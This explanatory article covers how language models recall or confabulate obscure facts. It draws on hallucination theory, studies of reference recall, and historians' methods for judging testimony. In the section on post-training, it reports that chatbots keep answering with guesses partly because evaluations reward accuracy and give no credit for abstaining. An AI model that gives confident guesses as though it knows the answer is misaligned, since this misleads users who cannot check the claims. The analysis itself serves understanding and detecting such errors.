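# Telling recall from confabulation in language model claims about obscure facts

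## What is the difference between recalling an obscure fact and making one up?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. They learn facts by training on a very large body of writing, including obscure facts that appear in only a few texts. When a user asks about an obscure fact, the model may recall it, giving the right answer because it learned the fact in training. Or it may confabulate, producing a fluent, specific claim without having learned the fact. The two kinds of answer read alike, which is a problem when the user can't quickly look the fact up.

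In May 2025, for the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author and a computer scientist at OpenAI. None of the chatbots searched the web, and all three gave the wrong title and year. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002), DeepSeek's chatbot answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Meta's Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001).

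Someone who sees all three answers can tell that at least two must be wrong. But most people ask one chatbot once, and each answer looks plausible on its own. ChatGPT's even names the right university, is off by only one year, and comes close to the real title with "online algorithms". Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not help either. Kalai and colleagues asked another DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

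Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that rates of hallucination, the field's usual word for any false output, have dropped a good deal since the early models. But when they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in November 2025 what the letters PGGB stand for, all three answered wrongly, giving "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

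### How a model answers without looking anything up

A language model answers closed-book when it relies on its training alone, without search or documents. Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, but no library of texts for the model to consult. Suppose the text so far ends with "The title of Adam Kalai's dissertation is". The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. The program picks one, usually from among the more probable, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

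If the real title left a strong enough trace in the weights, "Probabilistic" gets most of the probability, and so does each correct word after it. If it left no trace, the probability is spread thinly over many words that often begin computer science titles, such as "Efficient" or "Algebraic". The program still picks one, then adds words that fit the ones before them until it has a complete, well-formed title.

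The reader sees only the model's words, not how probable each one was. The model may have given "algebraic" a probability of 95 percent or 2 percent, and the sentence would look the same. Specific detail is no better as a sign of recall. A person who cites a page number has usually seen the page, but a model generates a page number as it does any other token, and a precise answer is no harder to generate than a vague one.

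Training explains part of this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Thousands of dissertations show what a title sounds like, but perhaps only one or two pages give the title of the dissertation by Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. Kalai and colleagues base a statistical theory of error on facts that appear only once in training. Developers also train models to abstain, or decline to answer, when they lack an answer, and some models now do so often. An answer given without a disclaimer may still be either recall or confabulation.

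### Four ways to arrive at an answer

An invented example helps because everything about it is known in advance. Marta Ellingsrud, a Norwegian botanist, came from Bodø, worked in Bergen for forty years and died in March. Two obituaries in the training data mention her work in Bergen, but neither mentions her birthplace or the month she died. Her assistant, Olav Tveitmoen, came from Molde and appears in no training text.

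| Case | Question | Model's answer | Truth | What produced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Where did Ellingsrud work? | Bergen | Bergen | The obituaries gave the fact |
| Lucky guess | In which month did she die? | March | March | Nothing about her; some month had to come out |
| Associated error | What was her birthplace? | Bergen | Bodø | The obituaries tie her name to Bergen |
| Unassociated error | What was Tveitmoen's birthplace? | Oslo | Molde | Nothing about him; many Norwegians come from Oslo |

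Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two errors in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, calling them associated and unassociated hallucinations. Their example of an associated error is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Text about Obama often mentions Chicago, so his name leads the model to produce the city even when the question is about something else. In their example of an unassociated error, the model places Brenda Johnston, a person it has learned nothing about, in Portland.

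The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, 12,293 fill-in-the-blank questions and sorted its wrong answers by how strongly each depended on the subject's name. The model got 3,506 right, made 1,406 associated errors, which depended strongly on the name, and made 7,381 unassociated errors, which did not. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94 percent of all answers were unassociated errors and only 1 percent were associated errors. For the most viewed subjects, the shares were 34 and 14 percent. So the main danger with an obscure person is invention, while with an obscure fact about a famous person, the model also has plenty of real material from which to draw the wrong answer.

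A false answer that repeats a mistake in its sources fits the table badly. If both obituaries had wrongly given Bergen as Ellingsrud's birthplace, for example, a model might have repeated the error. By the definitions in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026), that model would be misinformed rather than confabulating. Under Cheang and colleagues' method, the answer would probably count as an associated error, since it depends heavily on the name. The difference matters to a user mostly when tracing the claim, because a source for it exists.

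### Why a true answer may not be a known one

Suppose a user doubts the answer "March", writes to a parish office in Norway, and learns that it is correct. The check shows that the claim was true, but not that the model had learned it. The same model, asked for the month in which each of twelve equally unknown botanists died, would get about one right by chance. Only learning would give the user grounds to expect the model's next claim about Ellingsrud to be right as well, so trusting that claim more because of this check would be a mistake.

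Philosophers of memory have faced the same question about people. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) discusses a patient who has lost access to the facts of his own life but happens to give the right number when asked his age. Bernecker still counts this as confabulation because of how the answer was caused. On his account, a genuine memory depends causally on an earlier representation of the fact, so that a different past would have produced a different memory. He rejects the rival view that confabulations are simply badly justified claims, because some genuine memories are also poorly justified and some confabulations are well supported.

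Bernecker was writing about people, but the test applies fairly well to models. The model would have answered Trondheim to the question about her work if the obituaries had said so, but it would have answered March even if Ellingsrud had died in April. For a model, "knowing" a fact need only mean that its answer depends in this way on what the training text said. An ordinary user cannot rerun the training with different obituaries, so any evidence about whether the model knows a fact has to be indirect.

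Researchers often don't make the distinction either. Cheang and colleagues label every correct answer a "factual association", however the model produced it, so their 3,506 correct answers must include some lucky guesses. It is hard to say how many, but the share will be larger when there are few possible answers, as with months or nationalities, and close to zero for something like a dissertation title.

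### Where the word "confabulation" comes from

The word "confabulation" comes from medicine. Korsakoff first described it in 1889, in patients with amnesia, according to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry*. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that in 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished dream-like inventions from what he called confabulation of embarrassment, in which a patient covers a gap in memory. The patients believe what they say and do not mean to deceive anyone, and doctors have long called this "honest lying".

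*Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, a patient with damage to the frontal part of his brain. He correctly reports that he is married with four children, but says he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years. When someone asks how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false and serves only to support his first false claim. A language model questioned about a fact it made up may likewise make up more to support it.

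Most confabulations are mundane. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that fantastic confabulations were under 5 percent of the total in their studies. The rest were mainly habits and repeated events that patients mistook for one particular occasion. They compare two patients' accounts of falling ill. One woman said that she had a sore throat and could not go to school, and that her mother called the doctor. The other patient described waking with a strong headache, vomiting, and being unable to keep her eyes open. Neither account sounds made up, but the first patient was 67 years old, so hers was a confabulation.

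Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "confabulation" is the better word for what language models do. A hallucination is a perception without an external cause, and a language model perceives nothing. Instead, it fills a gap with something plausible. They concede that "confabulation" is less familiar and less vivid. De Boer and colleagues also prefer the term, but limit the likeness to outward behaviour because a model has no memories of past episodes and no self-awareness, so the honesty in "honest lying", as confabulation is sometimes called, has no clear counterpart in a model.

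The meaning of "confabulation" is still unsettled. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", where the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers the program draws. That definition suits their detection method, but it excludes lucky guesses and false answers that come out the same every time. The wider sense, a specific claim made without knowledge of the fact, suits someone who has a single claim and does not yet know whether it is wrong. This sense covers the lucky guess and both kinds of error in the table.

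### What makes a fact hard to check

For a user, a fact is obscure mostly because it is hard to check. Kalai's dissertation is a mild case, since a user could look it up in a university catalogue in minutes. Checking a claim about an article's contents may require access to a paywalled journal, and checking one about a nineteenth-century land sale may require a trip to an archive that nobody has digitised. A Georgian newspaper may be free online but useless to someone who cannot read Georgian. The difficulty therefore depends on who is checking, and an archivist can answer in an afternoon a question that would take someone else a month.

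A claim is hardest to check when a record of the event may never have existed, because even a long search that finds nothing doesn't show the claim is false. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examines 366 daily anecdotes that a language model wrote about Renze's own life. A second model compared each scene with Renze's memoirs, published writing and talks. The record confirmed 12 scenes, contradicted 19, and did neither for the other 335, though the exact split is rough because a language model assigned the verdicts. Many of the unverified scenes put real employers and real people into situations that look invented, but Renze points out that they may have happened without anyone recording them.

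A fact that appears in few texts is hard for users to look up, and a model has had few chances to learn it, so the claims that most need checking are often the hardest for users to check.

### Base rate, AUROC and likelihood ratio

Claims often can't be checked directly, so we need to judge how informative an indirect sign is. Three measures are useful for this.

The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that are true before any test is used to filter them. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, 3,506 of 12,293 claims were true, or about 29 percent. The rate ranged from 5 percent for the least viewed subjects to 52 percent for the most viewed. A larger model would have a higher base rate, and so would one that abstains when it has no basis for an answer, so a base rate applies only to a particular model and kind of question.

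AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector gives a random false claim a higher suspicion score than a random true one. If a detector scores three false claims 9, 7 and 4, and two true claims 5 and 2, the false claim scores higher in five of the six false-true pairs (all but 4 against 5). The AUROC is therefore five sixths, or 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cheang and colleagues found that detectors that read a model's internal activity reached 0.86 to 0.93 on LLaMA's unassociated errors, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on its associated ones.

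AUROC does not depend on what proportion of the claims are false, so an AUROC of 0.83 does not mean that 83 percent of the claims a detector flags are false. If each true claim in the example were copied a hundred times, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but flagging every score above 3 would now catch a hundred true claims along with the three false ones.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false claims pass a test, then passing it has a likelihood ratio of 80 divided by 20, which is 4.

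The test passes 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, a ratio of 4, but the chance that a passing claim is true also depends on the base rate, the share of all claims that are true. Among 1,000 claims about little-known people, with a base rate of 5 percent, the test passes 40 of the 50 true claims and 190 of the 950 false ones, so about 17 percent of the passing claims are true. Among 1,000 claims about well-known people, with a base rate of 52 percent, it passes 416 of the 520 true claims and 96 of the 480 false ones, so about 81 percent of the passing claims are true.

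## Why do language models invent rare facts, and when is that most likely?

As those base rates show, a model can be right far less often about little-known subjects than about well-known ones. It may fail on a rare fact because no training text stated it, or because the model learned it too weakly to recall it. In either case the model could say it doesn't know, so we also need to explain why it answers anyway.

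### Why true training text still leads to false statements

Mistakes in the training text cause some false answers, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only on true statements would still produce false ones. Their argument concerns the base model, which is the model produced by pretraining, the first stage of training. During pretraining, the model learns to give each piece of text roughly the probability it has in the training text. Later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into a chatbot.

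Pretraining aims to make a model match the wider body of writing that its training text was sampled from. That writing includes true statements missing from the sample, so a base model has to leave some probability for them. It often can't tell which unseen statements are true, so it gives some probability to false ones too. A program could avoid stating falsehoods by replying "I don't know" to everything or by copying out random training documents, but neither approach would match the wider body of writing.

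To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues turn the text generator into a judge. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the (true) training distribution and the other half are random plausible falsehoods. The model labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise labels it an error. The researchers then prove that

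err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and err_iiv is the share of test statements the model labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible valid and false statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to all the statements above the threshold with their total probability in the training distribution.

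The proof covers the judge's two possible mistakes. If it labels a false statement valid, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, while the test includes it with probability 1/(2|E|). The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If it labels a true statement an error, the model gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, the judge's threshold. When δ is small, the model's total probability for statements below the threshold is about the same as in the training distribution. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of probability in that total, and the rest goes to false ones.

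Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the model's training data and the model can't abstain. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels them all errors. It therefore misclassifies the true half of the test, which makes err_iiv one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, almost exactly the chance that a random date is wrong.

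### What facts seen only once can tell us

This test is hard to run on everything a model might be asked, but there is a shortcut for arbitrary facts, where no pattern leads from the question to the answer. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, give the example of the publication year of *The Shining*, which a model must have read somewhere to know it. By contrast, a model can use a rule to work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without ever having seen those numbers.

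The shortcut uses an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species that turned up only once. By Turing's estimate, the next butterfly has a 20 percent chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20 percent of any further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model gives roughly that much probability to unseen birthdays, and nearly all of it goes to wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

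A model could recall every birthday in its training text, including those it saw only once, and still be wrong about 20 percent of the time. The once-seen birthdays matter because we can use them to estimate how many others the training text left out, not because models forget what they have read only once.

The figure of 20 percent is also slightly rounded. The full theorem, which holds with 99 percent probability, subtracts three corrections:

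err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, sr is the once-seen share, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. For birthdays, the first correction is about half a percentage point. The second is about 1.5 points with a hundred million examples but 12 points with a million, so the result is informative only for large training sets.

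### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the training examples cover the same mix of questions as people later ask. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that the answer to one question doesn't help with another. That fits birthdays and file numbers, but a surname may be a clue to someone's nationality, so a model can do better there than the theorem suggests. Uzunoglu and colleagues point to science as a field where some unseen statements are more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas missing from the training data, and the models made more correct proposals when more of their training facts appeared only once. They also note that simulations by Miao and Kearns support the original link between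 such facts and hallucination.

For chatbot users, the bound's most important assumption is that the model is calibrated, meaning that δ is small. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by scaling some probabilities up or down. Post-training optimizes for other goals and may raise δ again. A chatbot that always said "I don't know" would have a δ of 1, and the bound would no longer require any errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and that they persist in chatbots partly because tests give no credit for abstaining.

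A theorem in *Innovation* (2026) assumes that few statements absent from the training text are true, and that the model has no basis for rating one such statement more likely than another. It does not require the model to be calibrated. Under these assumptions, almost every statement a model generates beyond its training text is false, no matter how its developers trained it. For arbitrary facts, a chatbot can avoid these errors only by not answering.

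*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*, acknowledges that the once-seen explanation fits scholarly references badly. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them, so few references should appear only once. Yet models have often invented references. The *Nature* paper suggests that this may be because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

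### Recall improves with model size and topic size

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how well models store references. (They are not the team that argued for the word "confabulation".) They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913 references. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works.

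An automated service, SourceVerify, looked for each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other catalogues, and compared it with the closest match field by field. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) each count for 25 percent of the authenticity score, the authors for 20, and the year and venue for 15 each. A matching field scores 1, a contradicted field −1 and an unconfirmed field 0, with part marks for partial matches. Fields the model left out don't count. A reference with the right title, authors and venue, the wrong year and no identifier would score (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 0.6. Another language model judged whether the reference suited the topic, and the researchers multiplied the two scores to get recall quality.

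Four people checked 288 of the references, and SourceVerify's results matched 94.4 percent of their ratings. In every mismatch, the service had failed to confirm a real paper, so the scores may be a little low. The lead author co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, but the reported agreement figures exclude that author's ratings.

The researchers fitted a curve to 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters (another word for weights):

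quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of OpenAlex works on the topic, which stands in for the amount of training text about it. σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Model size and topic size together account for about 60 percent of the variation in quality (R² = 0.599), and model size alone accounts for 42 percent. By this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many works.

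The formula gives these values for three model sizes and three of the topics:

| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Voter turnout | 10,283 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

These are rough averages. Models of the same size differed by as much as 0.23, probably because of how their developers trained them.

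### The floor, the ramp and the ceiling

At the bottom of the curve, which Smith and colleagues call the floor, models mostly fill in a template. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, produced 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Most of a list like this is probably invented, even if one or two entries are real.

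In the steep middle of the curve, models mix invented references with real ones and with real ones that have a wrong detail. SourceVerify fully verified 30 percent of the references from Llama's 8-billion-parameter model and could not verify 42 percent. The figures were 63 and 18 percent for the 70-billion model, and 72 and 13 percent for the 405-billion model. Most of the remaining references were partly correct, such as a real paper with the wrong year or co-author. Finding that a paper exists isn't enough here, because the detail the user needs may still be wrong.

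When a model's score is near the ceiling, more parameters or more texts make little difference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.81 overall, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the 38 models, scored 0.85. But a model can be near the ceiling on one topic while its score on another would still rise with more parameters or texts. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, some thirty times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has, to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout.

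A user can roughly forecast the quality of a model's answers before asking anything. For an open model, the developer usually publishes the parameter count, and a search in OpenAlex gives the size of the topic. For a closed model, the count is unpublished, but the user can still compare topics, because quality tended to rise with the number of works on the topic in 37 of the 38 models.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve by interference. A network stores more facts than it has separate directions in its internal space, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. A fact that comes up often leaves a stronger signal, and a larger network has less interference. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The researchers also couldn't prove that more training text causes better recall, because they had no access to the training data.

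These scores are probably too optimistic for a user with a particular obscure paper in mind, because the models chose which references to list and tended to choose well-known ones. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations. The median for the 405-billion-parameter model was 806, so the larger model recalled less famous work, but most researchers still wouldn't call a paper with that many citations obscure.

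### Facts a model has stored but fails to produce

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model never learned the fact. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated errors caused by ignorance from errors made despite knowledge. They asked three small models trivia questions and collected six answers to each. They counted a model as ignorant of the right answer if it never appeared, and as knowing it if it appeared all six times.

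Putting three wrong question-and-answer pairs before questions the models could otherwise answer correctly made them lose 11 to 24 percent of the answers. Even a prompt asking for factual and precise answers made them lose 4 to 12 percent. Under that prompt, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text recovered 9 to 51 percent of the lost answers, depending on the model and prompt. The same instruction did very little when a model had never learned the fact, producing the right answer at most 3 percent of the time.

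In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied the same distinction in larger models. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model had encoded a fact, meaning that its weights held the fact in some form, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer should come. In one task the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question that replaced the last sentence. They collected eight answers per task and counted a fact as encoded if more than half the gradable answers on either task were right.

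The recall test left out the article's text. Two of its four questions followed the direction of the article (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). To pass, a model had to get more than half of its gradable answers right on each question.

The best models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without thinking, which here means generating intermediate text before the final answer. In models trained to think, doing so recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with no more than 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Since none of the questions needed several steps of reasoning, Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has already stored.

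Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring, because encoding requires only one success out of two while recall requires four out of four. But even on a gentler test, with questions only in the article's direction, GPT-5 still missed about 17 percent of the facts it had encoded.

Thinking doesn't help with everything. In the study of references by Smith and colleagues, Qwen3 32B scored 0.21 with thinking and 0.29 without it, and Qwen3 14B also did worse with thinking. Only Qwen3 8B improved, from 0.05 to 0.11. A small model may have stored too few references to recall, even with thinking.

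### Why Wikipedia facts may flatter the models

Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to prioritize it in training. This makes it useful for studying recall, but a poor guide to facts that hardly anyone has written down. Even the least viewed fifth of their pages are encyclopedia articles, which other websites often copy. The researchers also used web searches to filter out ambiguous questions and discarded more than half of their candidate facts, so the remaining facts were probably easier to find online than most.

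This test would not have included a nineteenth-century land sale recorded in one undigitised ledger. Unless someone put the sale into a text that the model trained on, the model can't have encoded it, and more thinking won't recover it. The finding that 95 percent of facts are encoded therefore shouldn't reassure anyone asking about parish records or local court cases. Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other sources.

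### Questions that carry the most risk

Rare subjects are risky even when they have Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least viewed fifth of pages, nearly as many as the 99.5 percent from the most viewed fifth. But it directly recalled only 63 percent of the encoded facts from the unpopular pages, compared with 85 percent from the popular ones. Thinking added about 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones, so turning it on is most useful when the subject is obscure.

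Models can still invent details about a famous subject if few texts give those details. Every page about a person may mention their profession, while only one gives their date of birth. Dates and file numbers are especially risky because a model can't work them out from other facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives obituaries and town meeting notes as likely sources of facts that a model sees only once in training, whereas models rarely get country capitals wrong because so many texts repeat them. A model is also much less likely to guess a file number correctly than a month.

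Recall also depends on the direction of the question. An obituary of Marta Ellingsrud, the invented botanist, would give her name and then say that she worked in Bergen. "Where did Marta Ellingsrud work?" follows that order, while "Which botanist worked in Bergen for forty years?" reverses it. In the Wikipedia test, GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of its encoded facts when the question followed the article's order and 74 percent when the question reversed it. Thinking narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could pick from a list of answers, so the models had learned the connection but had trouble producing the name. Rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference. A user who already has a candidate name can therefore do better by asking where that person worked than by asking who worked there.

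## How do historians judge testimony they cannot check directly?

A user who knows which questions are risky must still judge the particular answer they get. Historians have long faced a similar problem because they cannot observe the past. The French historian Marc Bloch points out in *Introducción a la Historia* that no Egyptologist has seen Ramses. Most of what survives is writing, and the people who wrote it may have lied or made mistakes.

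In *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), the French historians Langlois and Seignobos compare the historian to a chemist who knows a series of experiments only from his laboratory boy's reports. The chemist can only ask how the boy came to report what he did. Their book and Ernst Bernheim's German manual of 1889 became two of the best-known guides to asking that question about documents.

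### External and internal criticism

In external criticism, the historian asks who wrote a document, when and where, what earlier texts the writer used, and whether the surviving copy matches the original. Forgers sometimes give themselves away by mentioning something that did not exist yet. Most ancient texts reach us as copies of copies, so a historian who doesn't check the copy may blame the author for a scribe's mistake. But a document can pass all these checks and still contain falsehoods because, as Langlois and Seignobos point out, calling it authentic only means that its origin is certain.

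Internal criticism deals with what the author wrote. The historian asks what the author meant, whether he believed it, and whether he had good grounds for believing it.

Authors who don't believe what they write usually have a motive, such as to gain something, help their party, look important, please their readers or tell a better story. The motive may be one a modern reader wouldn't expect, as when Charles IX of France falsely boasted that he had organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre. Sometimes authors write something false because a rule requires it. The minutes of a meeting may give the wrong hour, or list someone who wasn't there, because the secretary has to make the meeting look as if it followed the rules.

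Sincere authors can still be wrong, so the historian also asks about competence. Was the author close enough to see and hear? Was he paying attention, and did he understand what he saw? How soon did he write it down? Langlois and Seignobos treat memoirs as second-hand documents even when the author was present, because years of other memories have mixed with the original one. Authors also often estimate facts that nobody can observe directly, such as the number of dead in a battle.

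*On the Reading of Historical Texts* (Wineburg, 1991) quotes a diary entry that is good for practising these questions. It concerns the fighting at Lexington, Massachusetts, that began the American Revolutionary War on 19 April 1775. Ezra Stiles, the president of Yale College, wrote that Major Pitcairn, the British commander, insisted until his death that the colonists fired first.

Stiles sided with the colonists, so he had little reason to invent a claim that counted against them. But he wasn't there. He got the story from a Governor Sessions, and it went back to a Mr Brown of Providence, who got it from Pitcairn. Pitcairn was there, but he had an obvious interest in blaming the other side and, according to the same entry, admitted that he did not see who fired first. So although the diary is fair evidence of what Pitcairn believed, it is a poor basis for deciding who fired.

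### Why historians judge single statements

Both halves of that verdict are about the same sentence in the same diary. Langlois and Seignobos make it a general rule that historians must break a document into its separate statements and judge each one. In a record of a sale, they separate the date, place, seller, buyer, object, price and each of the conditions. A clerk who copied the price correctly may have got the date wrong.

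In *Introduction to the Study of History*, Langlois and Seignobos warn against labelling a whole document reliable or unreliable. They expect readers to resist this advice, because the natural impulse is to sort authors into the trustworthy and the suspect, then believe everything the trustworthy ones wrote. *Evidence Explained*, a modern guide for researchers, gives the same warning. Yet a seven-step summary that often circulates under the names of Bernheim, Langlois and Seignobos gives nearly the opposite advice. It allows historians to trust a whole account if outside evidence confirms part of it and nobody can check the rest. *Introduction to the Study of History* does not permit this.

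Finally, historians give each statement a label such as worthless, suspect, probably true or of unknown value. The only final verdict is "null and void", which applies when the author can't have had any information about the fact. Every other verdict is a matter of probability, however good the witness.

When a fact rests on one witness, Langlois and Seignobos want the historian to write "Thucydides states" rather than assert the fact. They admit their colleagues seldom do this. As a result, little-known periods can look more certain than well-known ones. Hundreds of people described the French Revolution and contradicted one another, while Herodotus alone described the wars of the Medes, so nobody contradicts him. A chatbot's claim about an obscure person also looks more certain than it should, because the user is unlikely to come across anything that conflicts with it.

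### How historians and students read about Lexington

Langlois and Seignobos described how historians ought to read. Wineburg studied how they actually read by giving eight historians and eight high school students the same eight texts about Lexington. The texts included a sworn statement by 34 colonial militiamen, the Stiles diary, a London newspaper story, a 1963 school textbook and a passage from a 1961 novel. The participants thought aloud as they read, then ranked the texts by trustworthiness. In the companion article *Historical Problem Solving* (1991), Wineburg describes the experiment as covering pictures as well as texts.

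The historians looked at who had written a text before reading it 98 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the students. The historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel. The textbook's author wrote that the colonists "stood their ground", which neither the British nor the American eyewitness accounts support. One student with perfect grades ranked the textbook first because he thought it was "just reporting the facts".

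Knowledge of the period doesn't explain the gap between the historians and the students. Only four of the historians specialised in America, and two students outscored one of the historians on a short quiz about the Revolution. A medievalist who got a third of the quiz right still read a colonial leader's letter much as the specialists did, asking what its author wanted readers in England to think.

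Three terms from this research have become standard in history teaching. Cowgill and Waring (2017), in *Historical Thinking*, define sourcing as considering a document's author and origin before reading the rest. They define contextualisation as placing the document and its events in their time and place, and corroboration as comparing its details with other documents.

One historian used two of them within a few seconds. He read that the colonists had drawn up in "regular order", remembered an earlier description of their formation, and flipped back to compare. When he saw that the description came from the novel, he laughed and rejected it. A student had also distrusted the novel when he first read it, but by the last document he was relying on its details without remembering where he had got them.

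Cowgill and Waring repeated part of the experiment with seven social studies teachers and six students. Across all their reading, the participants checked the source first only three times. Teachers did so all three times, but so rarely that teaching the subject apparently doesn't give people the habit. One student thought a colonist had written an account until he reached the citation at the end and found that the author was a British officer.

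These studies are small, and they measure how people read rather than whether they reach the truth. Trained readers can also go too far. In Wineburg's example, two historians took the word "peasants" in Stiles's diary as a sign of upper-class contempt, but in 1775 the word could also simply mean people who worked the land.

### When historians judged websites

Wineburg later tested historians on websites, a less familiar kind of document. One might expect them to do well because they "sleuth for a living", as he told Stanford News (2017). In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) compared ten historians with ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates by watching them judge live sites under time limits.

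In one task, the participants compared articles on bullying from two medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members, while the American College of Pediatricians, which split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has a few hundred. The College's page has a logo, a summary in the style of a research paper and a list of references. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but half the historians wavered and 60 percent of the students preferred the College.

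Another task used an article against raising the minimum wage, on a site that a public relations firm for the restaurant industry had set up through an institute with a neutral name. In a third, participants had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job protections. The researchers scored the conclusions:

| Task | Top score | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
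| Identifying the College | 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Identifying the Academy | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Finding who was behind the wage site (before a hint) | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Finding who paid for the lawsuit | 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

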